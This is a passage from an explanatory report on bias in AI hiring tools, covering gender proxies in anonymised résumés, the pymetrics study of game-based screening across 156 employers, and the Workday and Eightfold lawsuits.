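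### Why deleting the word fails

Neutralising "women's" helps only if the rest of the résumé reveals little about the applicant's sex, but because of redundant encoding it usually reveals quite a lot. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", then trained classifiers to predict each person's sex from the remaining text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, so a classifier could not succeed just by predicting that nurses were women. A simple model based on which words appeared was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance. So many words had some correlation with sex that the researchers judged it impractical to delete them all.

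They also trained models to predict a person's occupation, which is closer to what a matching system does. With names and pronouns left in, one model correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Removing names and pronouns narrowed such gaps and hardly changed overall accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations and tended to favour the sex already in the majority. The neural network also gave more weight to the word "women" without the names and pronouns, much as the model in the example penalises the word once the column for sex is removed.

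Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, ran a similar test on real job applications, using a dataset of 709,000 résumés from eight US IT firms. They matched each man with a woman who had the same level of degree and broad field of study, similar skills and about as much experience. They then measured how well a classifier could tell the men's résumés from the women's, using the AUROC. This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's résumé. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

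With nothing removed, a simple model scored 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and web links lowered the score to 0.78, and removing a list of gendered words lowered it to 0.75. That list included "womens", so Parasurama and Sedoc had already gone further than Amazon's reported edit to that word. Removing hobbies made almost no difference, and a more powerful language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped text.

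Some of the remaining signals are easy to explain. "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, was among the words most predictive of a woman, and "eagle" and "scout" were among those most predictive of a man. Others look like ordinary descriptions of work. "Volunteered" and "organized" were associated with women, and "overhauled" and "surpassed" with men. An applicant who writes that she volunteered at a food bank is using one of the verbs most associated with women in these data.

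Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted more and more of the most predictive words. The AUROC was still 0.78 after 1,000 deletions and fell to 0.54, close to guessing, only after 40,000. These figures probably overstate how well deletion works, because the researchers did not retrain the classifier after each round. A retrained classifier might have found other clues in the remaining words.

Deletion can also make a model less accurate. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which applicants the firms had called back, and its predictions got worse once deletion had brought the AUROC for sex below about 0.7. But this model was predicting callbacks, not job performance. If the firms' recruiters had favoured men, some of the lost accuracy would have been in reproducing that preference, and an employer should be glad to lose it.

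### Later experiments on anonymised text

More recent studies show that the result depends heavily on what the text contains. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular groups. They scored each model's guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both failing to identify members of a group and wrongly assigning people to it. Without these additions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 for sex. Adding languages made no real difference, but activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

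This seems to contradict Parasurama and Sedoc, who found that hobbies hardly mattered. The results probably differ because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical hobbies, such as baking pastries for women and building custom PCs for men. Real applicants list less revealing hobbies, or none. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that identifying ethnic and cultural background also depends on how revealing the clues are. Language models recovered the applicant's group from de-identified résumés 76% of the time overall. Every model was always right with the most obvious clues, but with the faintest ones the rate ranged from 9% to 69%.

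Letters written by other people also contain such clues. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) took letters for applicants to a medical residency programme and made all names and gendered pronouns female. Models still identified the applicant's sex with 63% accuracy, and masking the most revealing words as well lowered this only to 60%. The signal is weak for any one applicant, but it can still produce a consistent difference when a matching system processes thousands of applications.

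Software that helps people write résumés can itself add clues to the applicant's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models 30 anonymised German job profiles and asked for a résumé for each profile under each of 40 names. The qualifications were the same for male and female names, so any difference came from the model's response to the name. The researchers then removed personal details and converted gendered job titles to common forms. A simple classifier could still identify the résumés written for women, with an AUROC of 0.90 for ChatGPT, 0.92 for Gemini and 0.75 for a version of the open model Qwen.

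Much of the difference came from a few harmless-looking words. The models used "Fachkraft", a neutral German term for a specialist, more often for women. ChatGPT more often used a gendered word with the same meaning for men, and this was still detectable after the researchers merged the word's male and female forms. The classifiers could barely tell German names from Turkish ones, so the result does not extend to every protected characteristic. The ChatGPT and Gemini versions were also small, and newer models may choose their words differently.

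Leininger and colleagues point out that being able to recover an applicant's sex does not prove that an employer discriminates. Something must lead a matching system to use that information, such as hiring records that favour men. In the worked example, the word would carry no penalty if men and women were hired at equal rates, however well it identified women. Anonymising résumés is therefore most likely to fail where an employer most needs it, because training on past decisions that favoured one sex rewards a model for finding the clues that remain.

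### Jared, lacrosse and a short commute

OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination* reports that another résumé-screening tool found being named Jared and having played lacrosse to be the two factors most predictive of an employee's success. *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, tells the same story and specifies lacrosse in high school. Both accounts are second-hand and give no figures, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

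Such a result could arise from a small sample. Suppose an employer has 200 staff and rates 20 of them as excellent, including all three of its Jareds. The rate of excellence is 100% among Jareds and about 9% among everyone else, so a model without safeguards against small samples will give the name a large weight. That weight depends on three people and may be due to chance. The weight on lacrosse may reflect more than chance if the employer has tended to hire and promote people from well-off schools, and OnLabor interprets the tool as selecting for applicants who were affluent and white. Anyone would question "Jared" in a list of important features, but few would question "Fachkraft" or "organized".

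Commuting distance is a harder case because employers have a plausible reason to use it. MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013) described how Xerox screened call-centre applicants with software from Evolv. Xerox expected to replace 20,000 of its 54,000 customer-service agents that year, and it lost money on anyone who left within six months because of the cost of training. Evolv's data suggested that people with short commutes were less likely to leave early. The blog post *Xerox Evolv(ing)* (2013) quotes a report by Evolv itself in which employees living within five miles of work had the longest median stay.

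Xerox also said that the data had widened its pool of candidates. Call-centre experience turned out to be a poor predictor of success, and the company began to consider the long-term unemployed, whom a filter for employment gaps would have rejected. It said that employees were staying longer and performing 3 to 4 percentage points better, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of this was due to the software.

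MIT Technology Review's report describes a short commute as something Xerox wanted, and does not support the often-repeated claim that the employer later dropped commuting distance because it tracked race. The concern about race is still reasonable, because distance from work carries information about race where Black and white people live in different neighbourhoods. If 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants live within five miles of a call centre, a rule that admits only applicants within that distance has an impact ratio of 0.5.

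Correcting biased hiring decisions would remove the penalty on the word in the worked example but would not solve this problem. People with long commutes may in fact leave sooner, so a model trained on accurate records of who stayed would still favour applicants who live nearby. The employer would have to decide whether the saving on training justified rejecting applicants who live further away, or whether it could keep them by changing their shifts or letting them work from home.

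## Pymetrics and game-based screening across 156 employers

Some vendors do without résumés because a résumé contains so many clues about an applicant. Pymetrics scores people on how they play short online games, so its models never receive an applicant's name, college or employment gaps. This should suit Joan Pruitt, who would play the same games as an applicant with a degree and no break in work. The company's marketing paper, *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes behavioural data as inherently fairer than the answers people give about themselves.

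Bommasani and colleagues studied the games' results in practice, using records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenue of more than $5 billion, and the average position drew 2,404 applications. The jobs ranged from warehouse labour to financial analysis and software development. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it ask to have confidential information removed but did not let it veto the findings.

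### From gameplay to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that aim to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, mentioned one that uses balloons to measure risk tolerance in an interview with Smith (*Q&A*, 2026). Software converts each person's play into numerical features. The code that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined in 2020 for an audit of the company had 64 of these features. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, their paper on the audit, gives the fullest public account of how pymetrics trains a model.

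An analyst from pymetrics first asks the employer what the job involves and how it measures performance. Then 50 to 100 current employees whom the employer rates as high performers play the games, and their results become the positive examples. The negative examples are the results of past players, sampled from pymetrics' database to resemble likely applicants. The model is a support vector machine, which draws the boundary that separates the two sets of examples by the widest margin. Applicants on the employees' side of the boundary get high scores. Pymetrics usually recommends those who score above 0.5 and, for many clients, marks those above 0.7 as "highly recommended".

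Before a model goes into use, a data scientist tests it on a third set of people, the "bias group". This group typically contains more than 10,000 past players who gave their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. If the model fails the four-fifths rule, the data scientist tries other combinations of features. Pymetrics says it deploys no model that fails this test.

This method defines a qualification as resemblance to existing staff. Suppose the hospital's payroll employees stop inflating a balloon after 20 pumps on average, while players in general stop after 30. The model will give caution a positive weight, whether or not caution helps people run a payroll.

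Choosing high performers has limited value because the model compares them with outsiders, not with their weaker colleagues. If everyone in a payroll office is cautious, the best and worst clerks will both be more cautious than the general player. The number of employees is also small for 64 features. Even if the employees were a random sample of players, about three features would differ significantly between employees and other players by chance at the 5% level.

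Pymetrics makes a similar criticism of traditional tests in its marketing paper. It argues that if an employer's successful staff are all white because of past hiring, a test designed around their characteristics will almost certainly favour white applicants. The same could happen with pymetrics' own positive examples, so preventing this bias depends heavily on the bias-group test. Bana suspects that the workforces in the study were not very diverse, but the researchers had no data on them.

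### Pooled and per-position results

Pooled across all positions, the recommendation rates look acceptable. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. Every group's rate is at least 90% of the white rate.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among flagged positions to 5%. After correction, 82 of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test (10.62%) had adverse impact against Black applicants, down from 136 before correction. Asian applicants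 faced adverse impact in 47 of 883 positions, and white applicants in only four. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, with 17 positions affecting women and one affecting men.

The 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986 applications). This is much larger than the 10.62% of positions they represent because these positions attracted more applications than most. A given gap is more likely to be statistically significant when more people apply, so the test may have missed equally large gaps in positions with fewer applicants.

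The 26% figure is a share of Black applicants' applications, although Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes it as a share of the applicants themselves. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one such position. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, about 7.5% of the total. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or 3.75%.

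Two invented jobs show how pooling can hide such a gap:

| | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 600 | 420 (70%) | 400 | 280 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Financial analyst | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 | 300 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 800 | 480 (60%) | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1.03 |

The warehouse model recommends both groups at the same rate, and the finance model's selection-rate ratio is far below the four-fifths threshold. Yet when the two jobs are pooled, Black applicants are recommended at a slightly higher rate, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommends most people. The pooled rates therefore reflect both how the models score applicants and which jobs they apply for.

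Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the authors' own summary, uses a different version, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and the two patterns cancel out. Bana told Smith that this was roughly what they found. Only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so the published results seem to fit the table better, although some models may have favoured Black applicants by smaller amounts.

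Grouping similar jobs also hides adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical occupations, 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact against Black applicants, but the combined ratio for those occupations was 0.81, just above the threshold. In sales, 2 of 64 positions had adverse impact. An employer of programmers would learn very little about its own model from a vendor's average, which the guidance for New York City's audit law appears to allow.

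When race and sex were analyzed together, about 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them. Some of the increase over 25.87% comes from the calculation itself, which divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group. That highest rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count people who did not give their race and could not test positions where too few did. For the positions they tested, the missing data could make the results too high or too low, depending on how the people who withheld their race played compared with those who gave it.

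Some of the 82 positions may fall outside US employment law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Even where that law applies, adverse impact does not by itself prove a violation.

### Whether the games reveal race

The study does not identify which features of the games carry information about race. Dan Jurafsky, one of its authors, told Stanford University that the team did not know what was causing the disparities. In the interview with Smith, Bana said her "guess" was that some of the behaviour the games record works as a proxy for race. She gave the example of risk, which may look very different to someone near the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it.

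The 2020 audit offers some indirect support. Wilson and colleagues, for a different purpose, compared the distributions of all 64 features between each pair of racial groups in one client's data, making 640 comparisons. One statistical test found significant differences in 112 of them, and another found them in 214. The first test also found significant differences between the sexes in 19 of the 64 features, and the second found them in 30. At least some features therefore carried information about protected characteristics, even though the auditors found no obvious proxies, such as postcodes, in the training data. They did not name the features or say how large the differences were, and with thousands of players even a small difference can be statistically significant.

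But even a small difference in average scores can produce an impact ratio of 0.80 or lower. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The curves overlap so much that a person's score is a poor guide to their group. With a cut-off that half of the higher-scoring group passes, 40% of the lower-scoring group passes, an impact ratio of 0.80. If the cut-off is raised so that only 30% of the higher-scoring group passes, 22% of the lower-scoring group passes, and the ratio falls to 0.73.

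The measured disparity therefore depends on the cut-off. An employer that interviews only "highly recommended" candidates may have a larger disparity than Bommasani and colleagues measured at 0.5. Pymetrics' own procedure tests models at both cut-offs.

### Debiasing and the earlier audits

The marketing paper says that pymetrics "proactively" debiases each algorithm, complies with the four-fifths rule and checks its models frequently after deployment. The audit by Wilson and colleagues supports part of this. They read the source code and records from seven completed client projects, and concluded that the company tested its models as it claimed and did not train them on race or sex. They also supplied manipulated employee data to try to make the system produce a biased model. In each case the software either found a model that passed the test or reported that none did.

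Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist to keep a careless data scientist from uploading an untested model. The software itself would not have blocked the upload, but the auditors considered the checklist and review reasonable protection.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper says they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The agreed scope matters more than the funding, because the auditors did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how pymetrics checks models already in use. The audit that pymetrics passed covered its pre-deployment testing, whereas Bommasani and colleagues studied what happened to real applicants after deployment.

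A model can pass the first test and fail the second because applicants for a particular job differ from the bias group. Wilson and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. The bias group consists of past players who chose to answer questions about race and sex, and its makeup depends on which employers had used pymetrics before. Applicants to an investment bank in London or a warehouse in Ohio would differ from that group.

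Searching for a passing model creates another problem, because a data scientist who tries many combinations of features and keeps one that passes is more likely to keep one that passed by chance. If 10,000 players are split equally among five racial groups, each group has 2,000 people, and chance alone can easily move a measured ratio by 0.03. A model whose true ratio is 0.78 may then score 0.81 and pass. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, call the rule a crude test and argue that tests of this kind raise further concerns, including gaming, when developers use them as targets for building models.

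Checks after deployment should catch some of these failures. Pymetrics told the auditors that it re-tested models on real applicants and replaced those that failed. Some of the 82 positions may have used models that were later withdrawn, but that would not have helped the applicants those models had already rejected. The study counted 555 models for 1,746 positions, so a check that pooled all the positions using one model could miss a problem in one of them.

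The company's researchers had earlier published an analysis of real applicants that found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues' own pooled figures agree with that result, but they object that the analysis combined positions and employers. Bana added in the interview with Smith that the earlier research covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas.

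Pymetrics could defend its games by comparing them with the alternatives. By its figures, cognitive tests select 32 applicants of colour for every 100 white applicants, and résumé reviews select 74. In the 2026 study, the equivalent pooled figure for Black applicants screened with the games is 90. This comparison favours the games, but pymetrics chose the other two figures, and pooling may also make the games look better than they are. An employer that replaced the games with résumé screening could still end up with a larger disparity.

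Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*). Harver acquired pymetrics in August 2022 and the study's data end that December, so they cover only the first few months of its ownership. It is unknown whether pymetrics' current models have the same disparities.

### Rejection by every employer

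Applying to a second hospital may not get Joan a fresh assessment. If she applies to two employers that use pymetrics, and does so within 330 days, the vendor reuses her results from the games they have in common. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models used by more than one employer, linking 142 pairs of employers. If both hospitals used the same model, Joan would get exactly the same score twice.

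Few people in the data applied to two employers with the same model. More often, an applicant was scored by different models with similar weights on the same stored features. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The 10% is much firmer evidence because it is based on 35,712 people. The 4%, which Lichtenberg and others emphasise, represents about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

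If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate in the data, the share rejected by four would be

0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 = 0.03

or 3%. The researchers made a more careful version of this calculation, using the rejection rate of each position that people had actually applied to. Whatever the number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

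The excess arises because the same people keep getting low scores. Suppose applicants each apply to four positions, and half have a 70% chance of rejection at each one while the other half have a 10% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%, so if rejections were independent, 2.6% of applicants would be rejected from all four. The actual share is the average of 0.7⁴ and 0.1⁴, or 12%, and nearly all of them come from the first half.

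For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. Among applicants with four applications, 29% heard from no employer, compared with a predicted 33%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of applicants rejected everywhere in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

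The experiment is a weak comparison for this purpose because its résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. Real applicants differ in quality, and even employers with entirely separate methods would tend to reject some of the same people. The excess could therefore reflect the shared vendor, real differences between applicants or both.

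Applying for more jobs lowers an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere, but more slowly than it would if the decisions were independent. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced results for 939 people. Even the least successful of them would have received 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers also simulated applications to a narrower set of models that had assessed people with overlapping applications. In that simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

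If decisions were independent and half of all applications were rejected, each application would halve the risk of being rejected everywhere, and after ten the risk would be (1/2)¹⁰, just under 0.1%. In the simulation, each further application cut the remaining risk by only about a quarter. The figure of 25 counts different models, and several positions can use the same model, so a real applicant might need more than 25 applications. A recommendation also means only that a recruiter may look at the application.

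How much repeated rejection matters depends on whether the game scores predict job performance, which Bommasani and colleagues could not measure. If the games identify people who would do badly in all of these jobs, repeated rejection is partly a sign that the models work. If the scores have little to do with performance, the same people are rejected from one job after another because of how they played a balloon game, and employers turn away people who could have done the work.

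Wilson and colleagues saw a confidential presentation of pymetrics' own validation studies and urged the company to publish it. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to investigate for themselves by letting a random subset of applicants past the first stage regardless of their scores and seeing how they fare. This would reduce the problem of selective labels, because some hires would be people the model had rejected.

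## The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold

Few applicants have sued over screening software, likely in part because many people don't know when an employer uses it (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Two suits in California target the vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, applicants allege that Workday's software disadvantages protected groups. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, applicants object that Eightfold scores people using information they cannot see or correct. No court has yet decided whether either company did what the applicants allege.

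### Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has depression and anxiety. In Winston and Cooks's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), his lawyers accuse Workday, which sells human-resources software, of screening out applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening features, and that every one rejected him although he was qualified. Some of the rejections arrived within an hour of his application or outside business hours. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Atlanta. According to BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the college could have indicated his race.

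How surprising 100 rejections are depends on the jobs. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had that chance each time and the decisions were independent, the probability of 100 rejections would be

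(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ = 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. But that average includes jobs that accept a large share of applicants. If each job drew 250 applicants and hired one, an average applicant would have a 67% chance of 100 rejections. Mobley says he was turned down at the screening stage, which is less common. Even so, if each employer interviewed five of its 250 applicants, an average applicant would have a 13% chance of getting no interview in 100 attempts.

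The speed of the rejections is better evidence that software made some of the decisions, but it does not show whose rule the software applied. Software also rejects people immediately, at any hour, when they fail a knockout question written by the employer.

### What Workday's software does

Court papers describe Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature in the most detail. According to Workday's account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the feature extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or the software can't produce one.

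The plaintiffs also challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog's summary of court filings, reports Workday's position that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Workday adds that each customer turns them on and configures them.

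Another product, the Workday Assessment Connector, links the case to pymetrics. The plaintiffs allege that it learns which protected groups an employer disfavours and then recommends fewer people from those groups. They also allege that its algorithms train only on a company's current employees. Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features, but introduced no evidence of this.

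How a proxy could affect the result depends on which description is right. If a model learns from current staff, attending a college that few of them attended can lower an applicant's score, whatever the job requires. A tool that only compares skills would ignore Morehouse unless it treated the college as evidence of a skill. Such a tool could still give older applicants lower scores if, for example, they used older names for the same skills. BIN reports that Workday disputes the claim that it trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces.

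Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. This is a reasonable answer to an accusation of deliberate discrimination, but a qualification can also be a strong proxy for race, as a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, is. Workday also says that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The results of those tests for each job and group would be more informative than an assurance about the tools' inputs.

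### The vendor as an agent

Workday argued from the start that it supplies software and that its customers do the hiring. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it. In July 2024 she dismissed the amended complaint's claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

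She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional hiring task of deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. The disparate-impact claims, which do not require proof of intent, could therefore continue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* quotes her reasoning that the number and timing of the rejections, and the allegation of biased training data, supported a "plausible inference" that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. A plausible inference is enough for a case to continue, but winning at trial would require much more.

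Lin also set a limit on the agent theory. Workday would not be liable as an agent if its software merely applied criteria that the employer chose. In that case, she wrote, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet that the employer uses to sort applicants by age.

Joan Pruitt, at 47, is old enough to bring an age claim. On this theory, she might have a claim against Workday if Candidate Skills Match reports her as "low", but not if Workday's software applies a knockout rule the hospital set up to require a bachelor's degree. In that case, she might have a claim against the hospital. Degree and gap filters, whose effects are the easiest to understand, therefore mostly fall outside the case. A vendor could reduce its legal risk by selling only simple filters, even if employers then used them to reject more people.

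California law may make a vendor's position harder. On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. *Raines* makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, so Workday's liability need not depend on whether its customers are liable. Because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, applicants who live and seek work in other states may also use the Act.

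### The age collective

In a collective action, people with similar claims sue together, but each must opt in. On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. The standard at this stage is close to plausibility, and meeting it only allows the plaintiffs to notify other applicants.

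Workday argued that nobody belonged in the collective because it does not recommend applicants. Lin replied that a "low" result from Candidate Skills Match could count as a denied recommendation if the employer received it. She left open whether "good" or "fair" would count too. Workday also objected to the size of the group, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might be able to join. Lin did not consider an allegation of widespread discrimination a reason to withhold notice. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that she later refused to exclude people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024, after the suit began.

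Applicants usually know where they applied but not which features the employer had turned on. In its *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California proposed that applicants list the employers they had applied to. An outside administrator would then check those employers against Workday's list of customers that had enabled AI features. Applicants with a match could opt in, and the parties would then ask the employers what the software had reported. At the final stage, the plaintiffs would have to show that the AI had not recommended the members of the collective. More than 15,000 people have joined.

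Workday also said there was no way to determine applicants' ages. Lin answered that a graduation year or work history would often be available as a proxy for age, and cited an age case against Google in which the court had told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates for this purpose. Matching software that receives those fields could estimate ages too. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the software gives older applicants lower scores as a result.

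On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. The argument could have ended the age claim, and federal appeals courts in two other circuits had accepted it. Workday also pointed to Congress's failed attempts to amend the act to cover applicants. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin rejected this point because the Supreme Court has rejected similar ones, and that she found the EEOC's longstanding view that the act covers applicants persuasive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately because an early appeal would not bring the case materially closer to its end, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). Given the disagreement with other circuits, Workday has good reason to raise the issue again after a final judgment.

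### Employment gaps as an alleged proxy for disability

Jill Hughes, who joined the suit as a plaintiff, has survived cancer and has asthma. In the March order, Lin dismissed her disability claim because the plaintiffs had made "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Lin let the plaintiffs amend it, and they filed a new version that month. It alleges that hiring algorithms can use gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery as signs of illness, and screen people out on that basis.

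The June order let this claim proceed on procedural grounds. Workday had argued that the new allegations went beyond the changes the court had permitted, but Lin disagreed. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, Workday did not challenge whether the allegations were sufficient, so Lin did not decide whether they would support a disability claim or whether Workday's software penalises gaps. She dismissed a claim by another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, about bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had never obtained permission to add it. For the same reason, she struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

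Proving the disability claim may be difficult even if the software does penalise employment gaps. Suppose 30% of applicants who have had a serious illness have a long gap, compared with 10% of other applicants, and a tool recommends 50% of people without a long gap and 25% of people with one. It will recommend 42.5% of those who have been ill and 47.5% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.89. A long gap halves a person's chance of being recommended, but the difference between the groups is modest because most people in both groups don't have one.

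With these rates, a study would need about 760 people in each group for a typical result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Researchers would also need to know who had been ill, which employers seldom record and applicants have good reason to keep private. Comparing applicants with and without gaps would be easier and would show the penalty clearly, but the plaintiffs would then have to connect gaps with disability, and some gaps, like Joan's, have nothing to do with the applicant's own health.

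### The dispute over a class action

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would let them represent other applicants without each one opting in. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and, in a separate motion, asked her to break up the age collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

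At this stage the judge will look more closely at the evidence. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argues that each employer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Bot Mutiny stresses that the court has made no such findings.

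Workday also criticises the plaintiffs' expert. It says the expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties had exchanged contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If this is accurate, it seriously weakens the age claim, which depends on showing that older applicants did worse and that the software was the reason. Lin's earlier suggestion of estimating age from graduation years might partly address this weakness, if the data include those years.

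Workday's argument from the plaintiffs' own declarations is less convincing. Workday says they describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail with or without such a feature. If a feature cut an applicant's chance of an interview from 2% to 1%, the rate of rejection or silence would rise only from 98% to 99%. Declarations from people who joined a lawsuit because they kept being rejected could hardly reveal that difference.

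The plaintiffs could weaken their case either by pooling data across positions or by testing each position separately. Lin wrote in 2025 that differences between employers would not defeat the claim if statistics showed that a single policy had a disparate impact overall. In the pymetrics data, however, the pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, even though 82 positions had adverse impact against them. If the results of Workday's features vary as much across positions, pooling them would help the plaintiffs argue for a single class but could make the disparity look small. Testing each position could reveal larger disparities but would support Workday's argument that the positions have too little in common for one case.

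### Eightfold's match score

Erin Kistler has a computer-science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product-manager jobs at PayPal. Sruti Bhaumik, who has more than ten years of experience in project management, applied to Microsoft in July and received an automated rejection two days later. Both employers use software from Eightfold, and neither woman got an interview. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the women's lawyers, Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues, accuse Eightfold of compiling secret reports on applicants. They do not accuse it of discrimination.

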